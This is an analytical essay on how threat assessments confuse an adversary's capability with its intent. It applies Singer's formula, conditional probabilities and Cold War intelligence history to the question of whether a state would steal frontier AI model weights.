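# Confusing capability with intent in cyber and AI threat assessments

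## What capability, intent and opportunity mean in a threat assessment

A threat assessment is a reasoned judgement of who might do what harm to a target, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Governments write them about foreign armies and terrorist groups, companies write them about hackers, and both now write them about the theft of advanced AI systems. Such an assessment might include the claim "China could steal this model", which is true if Chinese intelligence officers have the skills, the tools and some way in, even if they never try. "China will steal this model" is a forecast that they have this ability and also that somebody in the Chinese state wants this particular model, and that a team is ordered to steal it, acts on the order and succeeds. Treating the first claim as if it were the second confuses capability with intent. The evidence for the ability can be excellent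 while the evidence for the other conditions is thin.

"This model" here means a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A thief would want its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without having paid to train it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires the model's answers, which any paying customer can get, but not its weights, so others can distill a company's model on a large scale without stealing the weights.

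Copying weights over a network would be cyber espionage, which means entering computer systems to copy information without disrupting them. A cyber attack disrupts, damages or destroys the systems or the data in them. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access now to be able to disrupt systems later. A glossary from the US National Academies lists all of these aims under "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled and well-funded intruder. Such an intruder may intend to steal data, to damage a network, or "to plant attack capabilities for future activation". Knowing how skilled the intruder is does not tell an analyst which of these it intends.

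### The basic terms

Capability is what an actor can do with the skills, tools, people and money it has. Michael Cloppert, then an incident responder at the arms maker Lockheed Martin, gave an example in an essay for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. If a company runs flawed software and an adversary wants to use the flaw to steal data, the risk is lower when the adversary can neither write nor obtain the code to exploit it. Capability is also specific to a task. A team's ability to read a hotel chain's booking records does not show that it can move a very large file out of a guarded data centre unnoticed.

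Opportunity means the openings that let a capable and willing actor reach a given target. Cloppert treats it as a matter of timing and knowledge. Running software with an undiscovered flaw, he writes, is very different from running it once the adversary knows about the flaw. The openings an adversary sees may therefore differ from those that exist. His other example is the season when a company's staff choose their benefits, when a forged email about benefits looks normal.

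Intent is what an actor has decided, or is disposed, to do to a given target. Published definitions are inconsistent. The IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary that gathers definitions from elsewhere, includes one from an oil-industry security standard in which intent is a "state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". It also includes one from a sister standard in which intent is a course of action that the adversary means to follow. A desire is much weaker than a course of action, and an analyst with evidence of the desire can easily write as if it were evidence of the plan.

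A motive is a reason for wanting something. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo distinguishes a state's motives from its political intentions, which she treats as its foreign policy plans (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2013). The Chinese government has an obvious motive for wanting the best AI. That motive is consistent with stealing model weights, but it is equally consistent with training Chinese models, hiring researchers and distilling foreign models, so it doesn't show that the government plans to steal weights.

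In *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, Vandepeer (2011) likens capability and intent to the police formula of "means, motive and opportunity" but points out that police mostly use theirs to find suspects for something that has already happened. The crime proves that somebody meant to commit it, so motive only has to help find out who. A forecaster has no crime to start from and so can't take intent as given.

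General hostility is an attitude towards a whole country, whereas intent concerns a particular target. A state can have either without the other. Israel, a close partner of the United States, ran the spy Jonathan Pollard inside American naval intelligence in the 1980s, and a bitter rival may leave a given laboratory alone because an operation against it looks too hard or the likely gain too small.

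Intent can also take the form of tasking, an order that tells an intelligence service what to collect. Leaders may want a model but not order its theft, perhaps for fear of exposure. An order can also be so broad ("collect on foreign AI") that it covers a model nobody in the service has yet picked out. A specific tasking is the most concrete form of intent, but outsiders seldom see one.

Sometimes an adversary has no settled intent. Vandepeer cites the intelligence scholars Rob Johnston and Robert Mandel to argue that adversaries may not know their own intentions, and that analysts go wrong when they assume those intentions are fixed. This is a problem for an assessment of what China intends to do about a model that does not exist yet.

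### Singer's formula

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer put capability and intent into one line, in a paper on Cold War disarmament called *Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer gave the idea a memorable form, but it was not new. Vandepeer traces it to a 1936 manual, Edwin Schwien's *Combat Intelligence*, which weighed capabilities against intentions in the case of the German Second Army at the start of the First World War. He also finds it in American and British intelligence papers of the late 1940s. The US National Security Act defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons. The British act of 1994 refers to "actions or intentions" and does not mention capability.

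Singer multiplied capability by intent because, as the American scholar Richard Betts put it in a line Vandepeer quotes, "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". If Singer had added the two factors, a country with a vast arsenal and no wish to use it against its neighbour would still score as a serious threat. Britain's nuclear submarines could destroy American cities, but American planners do not worry about them. Multiplication also gives the right result for a group that would love to destroy a city but has no means of doing so. The *Risk Lexicon* of the US Department of Homeland Security, or DHS (2010), similarly distinguishes an adversary, which may have the intent without the capability, from a threat, which has both.

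In *The origin of threat assessment*, a short post, the former defence analyst Greenhough uses the end of the Cold War as an example. She argues that the Soviet threat went to zero because the Soviet Union fell and the intent went with it, not because anyone removed the capability. She is broadly right, since Western fear fell much faster than the number of weapons did, but "zero" is too strong because the warheads were still there and a later government could form new intentions.

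Multiplying capability by intent also shows how much new information about capability should change a threat assessment. If estimated capability rises, perceived threat rises by that increase multiplied by estimated intent. The same new missile therefore adds much more to the perceived threat from a country judged hostile than from one judged to have little hostile intent.

Singer's formula describes how officials perceive threats. Its left-hand side is a perception, and both factors are estimates, so officials can be wrong about either one. Neither factor has a unit. Vandepeer calls the formula "quasi-mathematical" and does not suggest that analysts calculate with it. He writes about the threat of war and violence, though he allows that the approach could extend to espionage.

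Deterrence theory has the same structure. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982/83), Jervis splits the punishment an actor expects into how much harm it believes the other side can inflict and how likely it believes the other side is to inflict it. He writes that deterrence can misfire if the two sides hold different beliefs about either one.

Later writers added opportunity, and sometimes vulnerability, to Singer's two factors. Capability, intent and opportunity are now the standard trio well beyond espionage. The SANS Institute defines cyber threat intelligence as the analysis of an adversary's "intent, opportunity, and capability to do harm". GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* says mine-clearance teams use the same "threat triad" to work out what sort of improvised bomb they are likely to meet.

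### The formula as a chain of probabilities

Nobody can multiply two quantities that have no units. Probabilities do multiply, and they make the idea exact:

P(theft) = P(tasked) × P(attempt, given tasking) × P(success, given an attempt)

Every term refers to the same target and period, such as this model within the next two years. "Tasked" means someone with authority has ordered a service to get the weights. "Attempt" means a team has acted on the order, and "success" means the service has obtained the weights. Each "given" limits the question to cases in which the previous step has happened.

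An order does not always lead to an attempt, and the gap between the two deserves its own term. A service may give the order low priority, have no team free, find an easier source or decide that the consequences of getting caught would be too serious. Individuals may also back out. Vandepeer cites the failed London bombings of 21 July 2005, when one of five men carrying bombs reportedly dumped his in a bin and walked away without attempting an attack.

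Intent determines the tasking term and much of the attempt term. Capability mainly affects the success term, although a team that doubts its own skill may not try at all. Opportunity affects the attempt term through the openings the adversary sees, and the success term through the openings that exist. A flaw that no outsider has noticed won't prompt an attempt, while a decoy server may prompt one that fails.

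The chain leaves out thefts that nobody ordered. A freelance hacker might steal the weights and then offer them to Beijing, or an employee might take them unasked. Adding a second product for these thefts changes the total but not the reasoning about the first product.

Now write p for the tasking term, q for the attempt term and r for the success term, so that

P(theft) = p × q × r

"China could steal this model" means only that r is greater than zero, while "China will steal this model" means that p × q × r is close to 1. Because no probability exceeds 1, the product cannot be larger than its smallest factor, so p, q and r must each be close to 1. An analyst who writes "will" is therefore claiming near-certainty about the order, the decision to act on it and the outcome.

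The slide from "could" to "will" usually happens without anyone asserting all that. An analyst studies the hackers and the defences, arrives at a value for r and reports it as the chance of theft. In algebra, the analyst has set p and q to 1:

1 × 1 × r = r

The reported figure is too high by r − pqr, or r(1 − pq). It is right only if p and q are both 1, or if r is zero. For given values of p and q, the overstatement grows with r, so better proof of capability makes the error larger. A security test in which hired hackers steal the weights in an afternoon is strong evidence about r but no evidence of what anyone in Beijing has ordered.

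There are good reasons to set p and q to 1 deliberately. Worst-case analysis assumes that an adversary has the strongest plausible capability or the most hostile plausible intent, and an engineer deciding how thick to make a vault door may well start there. This gives an upper bound, because P(theft) can never exceed r. Problems arise when people further up the chain of command mistake that upper bound for a forecast.

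Security people often say that a determined attacker always gets in, and the chain shows what is true in that. If a team makes n independent attempts and each succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one succeeds is

r = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

which creeps towards 1 as n grows, however small s is, so long as it is not zero. The saying is sound as a claim about r. But it begins with the word "determined", and somebody has to go on wanting the thing, and paying for the attempts, for n to grow.

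Official vocabulary does not always separate these quantities. The entry for "threat" in the IADC Lexicon, which reprints the DHS wording, defines a threat as something that "has or indicates the potential to harm", which seems to describe r. But according to a note in the same entry, when calculating risk, the threat of a deliberate attack is generally the likelihood that an adversary attempts one, which is p × q. So two analysts can agree that "the threat is high" while referring to different quantities.

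### Why the factors are not independent

The values p, q and r are not independent. States build capabilities for things they want to do, so a capability is some evidence of intent, and a more specialised capability is stronger evidence. A unit that trains only on the kind of data centre where AI companies keep their weights is strong evidence of its government's plans. A general-purpose hacking team that could be used against ministries, banks and shipyards is only weak evidence of plans to attack any one of them. Learning of either should raise p, but the specialised unit should raise it much more, and neither should raise it to 1.

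Easy targets attract more attempts. Yarhi-Milo sorts states into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo powers. An opportunistic state would like a change in its favour and may have plans ready, but it will not act on them while the likely losses look high, so its q depends on the defences. Weak security then raises both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it works, and the product of the two, the chance of a successful attack, rises by a larger proportion than either. Capability also creates opportunity. *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes advanced persistent threats as adversaries whose expertise and resources allow them "to create opportunities", which means that a strong service need not wait for someone to leave a system exposed.

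The sources disagree on whether defenders can change an adversary's intent. Cloppert says they cannot, because intent follows from the industry a company is in and nothing the company does will influence it. DHS uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries who change some part of their intent in response to countermeasures. The two are probably talking about different things. Cloppert means a lasting desire for a certain kind of data, which is closer to motive and which a firewall does not remove. The DHS view better describes the decision to attack a particular company in a particular year.

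The chain can represent all this because each term is conditional on the step before it, but an analyst can't change one term and hold the others fixed. DHS gives a similar warning about estimates of crime or terrorism risk without countermeasures. It notes that such estimates are poor because they leave out how an intelligent adversary would respond to the missing defences. Someone who asks what would happen if an AI company dropped half its security has to revise both q and r.

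A related error can arise in estimating r, the chance of success given that a service chose to try. Services prefer targets they expect to breach, so their past success rate reflects their choice of victims as well as their skill. That rate is likely to overstate their chances against a laboratory they considered but chose not to attack.

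## Why analysts infer intent from capability, and when they may

Analysts usually come to treat an adversary's orders as certain without deciding to, because they can see capability much better than intent. George Tenet, who ran the CIA from 1997 to 2004, said in a speech that Yarhi-Milo quotes that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". From the mid-1960s, American agencies knew roughly how many warheads and combat aircraft the Soviet Union had and where it kept them, but they could not say why it wanted so many.

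### How one count comes to answer two questions

A government asks its intelligence service what an adversary can do and what it will do. Armies are hard to hide because they live in known garrisons, have to exercise from time to time, and are too big to disguise. But a decision to use the army may exist only in a few people's heads, or may not have been made yet. So the service recruits people who can count tanks and buys satellites to photograph them, and after some years it knows a great deal about what the adversary can do. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that work on Soviet capabilities took up virtually all of the agencies' effort.

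The government still wants to know what the adversary will do. The intelligence service has little direct evidence of that, but it has excellent data on the adversary's tanks. The data seem relevant, because nobody builds thousands of tanks without a reason. Analysts therefore infer the purpose of the force from its size, and readers who trust the count also trust the inference. Each step is understandable, but the analysts are now using the same evidence to judge both what the adversary can do and what it will do, and it is good evidence only for the first.

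### The US Army's rule against guessing

The US Army once tried to prevent this by telling its intelligence officers not to estimate the enemy's intent. In 1956, the CIA's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published a debate about whether the rule made sense and how far the CIA should adopt it. In *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, one contributor, Harold Kehm, explained that the rule replaced an older doctrine, under which officers estimated the enemy's mission and deduced his moves from it. After the First World War, the army decided that this doctrine encouraged officers to claim knowledge they could not have, and that it came close to urging them to guess the worst the enemy could do and rely on that guess entirely.

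Under the "capabilities doctrine" that replaced it, the intelligence officer lists what the enemy is physically able to do that would affect the commander's mission, and the commander tests each of his own options against every item on the list. A "capability" here means a course of action, such as an attack or a withdrawal, rather than the skill and equipment behind it. Kehm recalls an instructor who argued for the doctrine by citing the German general von Kluck, who in the First World War changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders. Even a correct reading of Kluck's intent could have been wrong within hours.

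By the 1950s the rule had become a taboo. Frank Stech, who studied the estimation of intentions for the US Navy, writes in *Estimates of Peacetime Soviet Naval Intentions* that the services explicitly prohibited their analysts from estimating an adversary's intentions "as recently as the 1950s". Kehm describes a looser rule. He points out that the army's manuals expected an intelligence officer to say which enemy capability was most likely if he had evidence for it, and that strategic intelligence had long considered intentions as well. He objects to a prejudice that treated a proposal to study intentions like a proposal to use a ouija board. Kehm was citing the manuals of his own day, so he is probably the better guide to the written rule, and Stech to how many officers understood it.

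Abbot Smith, a historian working in national intelligence, wanted the CIA to adopt the doctrine. Predicting what a nation will do takes divination and luck, he wrote in the CIA journal, whereas stating what it can do keeps "soothsaying" to a minimum. But a large country can do so many things that an estimate listing them all would be useless. Britain could conquer Iceland, for example, and the Soviet Union could give up its satellites and retire into isolation. Smith proposed leaving out a capability as improbable if using it would serve none of the country's aims, if its rulers could not bring themselves to use it, or if the consequences would be too bad.

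Each of those grounds is a judgement about intent. Smith therefore brought prediction back in when he chose what to list, and a reader who saw only the finished list might take it for a list of facts. He recognised that such judgements could be wrong. Few people, he noted, would have predicted that Tito would turn against Stalin or that the United States would abandon isolationism, so an estimator should reject many capabilities "as improbable but none as impossible". Some were too important to leave out, however improbable. No estimate on the Soviet Union would omit its ability to wage general war on the United States, although Smith thought it highly improbable that Soviet leaders would deliberately run grave risks of such a war. He also thought that policy-makers were entitled to several plausible alternatives, with the reasons for thinking each more or less likely, and that estimators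 who reported only the one they believed in had gone too far.

Smith and Kehm also disagreed about what "can" means. Smith distinguished gross capabilities, which are what a country can do if nobody interferes, from net capabilities, which are what it can do against opposition. Kehm thought gross capabilities were meaningless, since without opposition the Soviets could do almost anything, and he argued that a capability exists only under stated conditions. Kehm's argument was stronger, because a reader learns very little from "China could steal this model" until the author adds against which defences and in how much time.

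Colonel Sanford Kirtland made the sharpest attack on the doctrine in a 1954 thesis for the Air War College, arguing that only a commander with superior forces can plan against everything the enemy might do. Kehm replied that a weaker commander can also use the doctrine, to find the course that "would get your nose least bloody". Kehm's point holds, but a commander who cannot cover every danger has to decide which to leave uncovered, and he can hardly do that without some view of what the enemy is likely to try.

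Kehm describes a "successful" officer who taught his men to choose whatever gave them the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. The officer believed he was following the capabilities doctrine, but Kehm called it "a form of intentions-analysis" because the officer was assuming that the enemy would use that capability. In the chain of probabilities, he had set the chances of an order and an attempt to 1 while believing he had not estimated them.

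As a remedy, Kehm proposed that every estimate include a separate paragraph headed "enemy intentions", in which the officer would either cite his evidence or state that he had no reliable indications. An unsigned review of Kirtland's thesis in the same issue of the CIA journal argues similarly that intelligence officers sometimes estimate intentions regardless of the manual's instructions, so they should do it consciously. The reviewer worried about estimators who think they are handling scientific data when they are handling "speculative premises about enemy intentions".

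### How three governments judged their adversaries

Kehm was fairly optimistic about the paragraph on intentions. He thought a government's intentions were easier to determine than a single commander's, because past actions, economic conditions and domestic politics leave visible traces, and he praised the British for understanding Germany well in both world wars. The British record before the Second World War is less flattering. Yarhi-Milo studied it alongside the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980 and the second Reagan administration's view from 1985 to 1988, reviewing more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewing former officials.

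She tested three explanations of which evidence people use to judge an adversary's long-term political intentions. According to the capabilities thesis, they look at military power, especially build-ups and cuts. According to the behaviour thesis, they look at costly actions other than arming, such as invading a neighbouring country, withdrawing from one or joining a binding institution. Her own selective attention thesis is that political leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders, while intelligence organisations rely on whatever they know most about, which is usually the adversary's arsenal. In each case she checked whether opinions changed when the evidence emphasised by a thesis changed, and whether the people concerned cited that evidence to explain their judgements.

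President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, came to see a grand design in Soviet conduct in Africa, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw a series of opportunities. In February 1978 Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. He left out Soviet military capabilities, though they would have helped his case. Carter changed his mind only when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He had met Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna that June and thought they had an understanding, so he took the invasion personally. Vance concluded that the main motive for the invasion was defensive.

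In their National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments they write for the government, the American intelligence agencies instead inferred Soviet intentions mainly from Soviet strength. In 1978 they judged that Soviet assertiveness would probably last as long as Moscow saw its own strength rising and the West's declining. The CIA and the State Department's analysts thought the Soviets were opportunistic, while military intelligence thought they were expansionist. The agencies that believed the Soviet Union was more powerful also believed it was more aggressive.

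In the 1980s the two methods led to opposite conclusions. Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him almost as a friend. He also gave weight to real concessions, including the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and by May 1988 he was describing the "evil empire" as a thing of the past. The intelligence agencies saw the Soviets modernising their forces and held that Gorbachev's diplomacy was tactical and his aims unchanged. They did not revise that view until mid-1989, and five days after the Berlin Wall fell they still warned in an estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

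Counting forces can also lead analysts to underrate a threat. In the 1930s the British Chiefs of Staff reasoned that Germany would not risk a war until its forces were ready for one, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. The Chiefs had treated a lack of capability as a lack of intent, the reverse of the usual error. The British military attaché in Berlin used the same kind of reasoning but got the date right. He expected war in the autumn of 1939 because the German army would then be at its most efficient.

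British politicians had better access to Hitler than the Chiefs of Staff did, but some of them judged his intentions less accurately. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote after meeting Hitler in September 1938 that he seemed a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Sir Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office had concluded by mid-1934, largely from Hitler's writings and daily German speeches and broadcasts, that Hitler was determined to overturn the settlement in Eastern Europe.

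Yarhi-Milo reports strong support for the selective attention thesis and mixed support for the other two. Her book adds a fourth explanation, that observers infer intentions from an adversary's military doctrine. *Summary and Implications*, its closing chapter, reports that selective attention outperforms that explanation as well. She does not test which observers were right. She writes that she would first have to establish what the leaders in Berlin and Moscow believed their own intentions were. Her study therefore cannot show that judging intent from weapons misleads people more often than judging it from personal meetings. In hindsight, Reagan's liking for Gorbachev served him better than the estimates would have, and Chamberlain's confidence in Hitler was a disaster, but two cases are too few to support a general rule.

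The evidence about intelligence organisations is also stronger for America than for Britain. The British Chiefs of Staff may have stuck to counting military forces because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job, and Yarhi-Milo draws no definite conclusion from their case. All the observers she studies are Western democracies assessing dictatorships. Still, the American estimates cover two periods in which Soviet conduct differed greatly, and in both the analysts inferred intent from the same kind of military evidence.

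### How assumed hostility inflates the count

In April 1950 the CIA assessed Soviet capability and intent separately. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, but judged that having them would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The State Department's intelligence bureau and all the military intelligence offices dissented from that judgement, and according to Garthoff the CIA abandoned it under pressure two months later. Meanwhile NSC 68, the paper that set American policy for the early Cold War, had taken the figure of 200 from the CIA but ignored its view of what the Soviets would do with the bombs.

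The figure itself included a guess about intent. A forecast of future forces covers weapons the adversary has not yet built, so analysts have to guess how many it wants. *Prediction of Soviet Intentions*, an article from the CIA's archive, describes the agency's assessments of Soviet military and economic capabilities as "remarkably accurate" and its treatment of political intentions as much poorer. That may be fair for weapons that already existed and that satellites could see, but Garthoff's figures for the 1950s and early 1960s show how badly the agencies did when they had to project future forces.

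| Soviet weapon | What American analysts projected | What the Soviets had |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700 to 800, in projections of 1955–57 | No more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
| Tanker aircraft for refuelling in flight | 850 by 1959, in a projection of 1954 | About 70 |
| Intercontinental missiles | Up to 500 by mid-1961, in a projection of December 1957 | 4 in 1961 |
| Intercontinental missiles | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965, in an Air Force projection of June 1961 | 209 launchers in 1963–65 |

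These errors produced the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", two public scares about Soviet superiority. Garthoff blames a shortage of information and a preference for worst-case assumptions. Estimators thought such assumptions were prudent because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only provide some extra insurance. This preference affected how they interpreted new evidence. When the Soviets stopped testing intercontinental missiles for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had unsolved problems. Air Force analysts thought it had none and that the Soviets were already deploying it. They treated the lack of tests as evidence of a build-up, just as they would have treated tests. Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961. American analysts also made underestimates, including of Soviet military manpower in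 the early 1950s and the medium bomber force from 1954 to 1957.

Stech (1979), in *Political and Military Intervention Estimation*, traces the overestimates to an assumption of hostility that analysts never state, so nobody examines the logic behind it. This encourages them to assume the worst when in doubt. They also suppose that the adversary means to build as much as it can, and together these habits lead them to forecast all-out production. Yarhi-Milo found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, then used those projections to infer Soviet intentions, and did not always notice. They thus treated the large forecasts that came from assuming hostility as evidence of it.

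In a 1978 article, Garthoff identified ten common fallacies in estimating and imputing Soviet intentions. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), a conference paper that revisits his list, singles out the fallacy of inferring that Soviet capabilities beyond what deterrence requires must be meant for attack. That inference depends on the analyst's own estimate of how much deterrence requires. A Soviet general who expected to lose most of his missiles to an American first strike, and also worried about China, could arrive at a much higher estimate.

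Brzezinski was more careful with the same question. He told Carter in 1977 that Soviet programmes were going beyond the needs of legitimate deterrence, and added, "we do not know why the Soviets are doing this (intentions?)". He went on to say that the increased capabilities still had consequences for American security. He was right on both points, and he could see the consequences without a theory of Soviet motives.

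Analysts who think this way also tend to overlook their own side's influence on the adversary. Garthoff writes that American estimators almost never considered that Soviet programmes might partly be a response to American ones. They treated Soviet intentions as something fixed that they only had to measure. Stech's psychological explanation is that people find it very hard to attribute another state's bad behaviour to pressure from their own state, so they attribute it to the other state's character.

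Some critics thought the estimators were making the opposite mistake. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of the report by "Team B", a panel of outside experts whom the CIA brought in to challenge its estimates in 1976. The panel complained that the official estimates credited Soviet leaders with a Western idea of deterrence, as if they chiefly wanted to protect their country from American attack, and ignored how nuclear strength might help them coerce others. The warning is sound, because an analyst can project his own side's thinking onto an adversary as easily as he can assume the worst. But to show which error the analysts of 1976 were making, both sides needed evidence about Soviet aims that did not come from the size of the arsenal.

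### The case for reasoning from capability

The army had good reasons for its doctrine, and they still apply. Intentions can change much faster than arsenals. Kluck changed his within hours, and a coup or an election can change a government's, but a missile force takes years to build. Somebody planning a defence that will take ten years to build has to consider what the adversary will be able to do by then, because the people who will decide whether to do it may not yet be in office. Even the Air Force's missile forecasts look a little better on that timescale. It expected the Soviets to have 1,450 missiles by 1966, and they reached that number in 1971.

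Capabilities are also harder to fake than intentions. Kehm, who wanted officers to study intentions, conceded that the danger of deception was very real and that nobody could measure intentions as precisely as physical facts. A leader can easily lie about his plans, as Hitler did to Chamberlain, but faking an armoured division takes a lot of effort, and hiding one takes even more.

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato takes the argument furthest, holding that great powers cannot be confident about one another's intentions. *Against Optimism* examines the view that they sometimes can, based on first-hand information, a state's declarations, interests and actions, or many weak clues combined. Each kind of evidence can mislead. A stolen document records only what leaders intended when they wrote it. A government planning a war has good reason to say it wants peace. A state's interests may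 be compatible with several policies. A patient aggressor behaves well until it is ready to attack. Several clues pointing the same way may all come from one deception.

John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, draws a practical conclusion from the same uncertainty. In his theory of "offensive realism", as Yarhi-Milo summarises it, states must "assume the worst" about each other's intentions because no higher authority protects them from one another, and how aggressive a state will be depends essentially on its power. If that is right, prudent governments have to infer intent from capability. In Yarhi-Milo's three cases, political leaders instead worked hard to find out what the adversary wanted. But Chamberlain worked hard at it too, so their practice does not prove that Mearsheimer's advice is bad.

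### What uncertainty about intent permits

Even if every step of Rosato's argument is correct, it does not support an assumption of hostility. If nobody can know an adversary's intentions, nobody can know that those intentions are hostile. An analyst who cannot tell whether the chance of an order is 10 per cent or 60 per cent should report that range. An analyst who reports 100 per cent is claiming knowledge that, on Rosato's account, no great power can have.

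People resist this because the possible loss may be enormous. That is a good reason to prepare for something unlikely, but not to call it likely. If an analyst raises his estimate of the probability because the loss would be terrible, the minister who then weighs that probability against the loss counts the loss twice. The minister has to decide which defences to buy when intent is unknown, and he can do so sensibly only if the analyst hasn't inflated the probability. Garthoff makes the related complaint that nobody in Washington ever directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Intelligence officers sometimes settled the question themselves by hedging.

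Preparing for the worst case also has drawbacks. Richard Betts, who studied why intelligence fails, counted worst-case analysis among the popular remedies that are either impractical or create new problems while solving old ones. It can be expensive, and false alarms make people take later warnings less seriously. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its readiness at considerable expense because Egypt seemed about to attack, but no attack came. When Egyptian troops massed again that October, Israel's leaders did not order a general mobilisation until the morning of the attack, and the earlier false alarm had probably made them slower. According to Stech, this pattern continues because intelligence agencies fear failing to warn and their readers fear false alarms, so the agencies send many warnings and the readers dismiss them as hedging.

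*Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* notes that measures built for the worst case can be ineffective against a lesser threat, or do serious harm. They can also bring on what they were supposed to prevent, if the other side sees the preparations and makes worst-case assumptions of its own. *Half right, all wrong*, a Griffith University commentary on China, warns of "self-fulfilling prophecies" for that reason. It holds that Beijing's ambitions abroad are often extensions of priorities at home, which is a claim about intent and needs its own evidence. Analysts are even more inclined to assume the worst in cyberspace, because access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage.

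### When capability is evidence of intent

A different reply to Rosato is that some actions do give information about intent, because a state would not take them without the intent they suggest. This is the theory of costly signals, which Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have applied to relations between states. Yarhi-Milo explains that an action is costly if it uses up resources the state cannot recover or limits its later choices. Talk does neither, so peaceful and aggressive states can say the same things. Arming is expensive, and Glaser argues that a build-up can therefore convince others that a state is more dangerous than they had thought. A cut in forces should reassure them for the same reason. On this theory, an analyst may infer intent from capability if states with and without the intent would have behaved differently.

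Probability theory makes the condition exact. Let H be the hypothesis that a state intends to attack, and C the observation that it has built a certain force. Then

odds of H after seeing C = odds of H before × P(C | H) / P(C | not H)

The fraction is the probability that a state planning to attack would build the force, divided by the probability that a state with no such plans would build it. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that the state means to attack at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If an aggressor would build the force nine times in ten and a merely frightened state six times in ten, the fraction is 1.5 and the chance rises to about 27 per cent. If the frightened state would build it only one time in ten, the fraction is 9 and the chance rises to about 69 per cent. The force may be the same size in both cases, but there are fewer innocent reasons for having it in the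 second.

The fraction is close to 1 for a general-purpose capability, because states with no hostile intent toward the target have it too. If a force changes in a way that the state's ordinary fears do not explain, that change is stronger evidence of intent than the force's size. C must also be something the analyst has observed. A force projection that already includes the analyst's guess about intent cannot be used as C, because the guess would then count as evidence for itself.

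Yarhi-Milo's cases show how much observers can disagree about the size of that fraction. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, acknowledged that Gorbachev had conceded the missile treaty America wanted and that Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, but he thought neither showed that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had likewise failed to change Vance's more favourable view of Soviet intentions. Costly signals therefore don't always persuade, though a signal can be good evidence even when an observer ignores it. The cases also don't settle the dispute between Rosato and the signalling theorists, who may disagree less than they seem to. Rosato denies that states can be confident about each other's intentions, but a signal that raises an estimate from 20 per cent to 40 is useful even though it leaves plenty of doubt.

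A large fleet of tanker aircraft could have been the best evidence American analysts had of Soviet intentions. Refuelling in flight would have given the large Soviet force of medium bombers a much better chance of reaching the United States. A state that expected to use those bombers only in Europe would have had little reason to build 850 tankers. A fleet of that size would therefore have been strong evidence that Soviet planners wanted to reach America in strength, though it would not have shown whether they meant to strike first or to retaliate. But the analysts had largely assumed this capability when they projected the fleet in 1954. The Soviet air force then had no experience of refuelling in flight, and about 70 tankers eventually appeared.

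## How "could" is read as "will"

An analyst who has kept capability and intent apart can still blur them by writing "could", which may mean either that somebody is able to do a thing or that there is some chance of it happening. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted National Intelligence Estimates, pointed this out in a footnote to *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He thought the two uses were close but not identical. His example was that the Soviets could develop a certain radar "though we have no evidence that they are doing so", where "could" refers to ability.

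Kent's essay opens with a briefing officer who moves from "could" to "will". The officer reports a new airfield in a country called "the Blanks", with a runway of 10,000 feet, and says it is almost certainly military. He adds that the Blanks could easily lengthen the runways and turn the field into a strategic base. It is possible that they will, he says, or, if he is feeling bolder, "sooner or later they probably will". A camera had recorded the runway, and the parked aircraft were good evidence that the field was military. But the officer based his forecast on the flat terrain, which showed only that the runways could be lengthened. Kent observes that he had almost no evidence for what the Blanks would do, and that they might not have decided yet.

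### What speakers mean by "can" and what listeners hear

Psychologists have found a similar pattern among people outside intelligence work. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed participants how long a set of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to write natural sentences with "can" or "will". Participants wrote that the batteries "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but "can" last 3.5, the top of the range. They often paired "can" with "up to", and used "can" for the top of the range with bad outcomes as well as good ones.

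Speakers used "can" for the top of the range, which few batteries reach. Yet in a further experiment, people took "can" statements to describe probable outcomes, and "will" often suggested something probable rather than certain. Listeners therefore heard the two words as much closer in meaning than speakers had used them. Teigen and Filkuková call this a communication paradox, since a speaker may choose "can" because an outcome is extreme, and therefore rare, while the listener may still expect it to happen.

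The effect may be stronger for warnings. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen gave people statements about what cosmetics, drugs and other products "can" or "will" do, and asked how common those effects were. Participants thought harmful side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended benefits.

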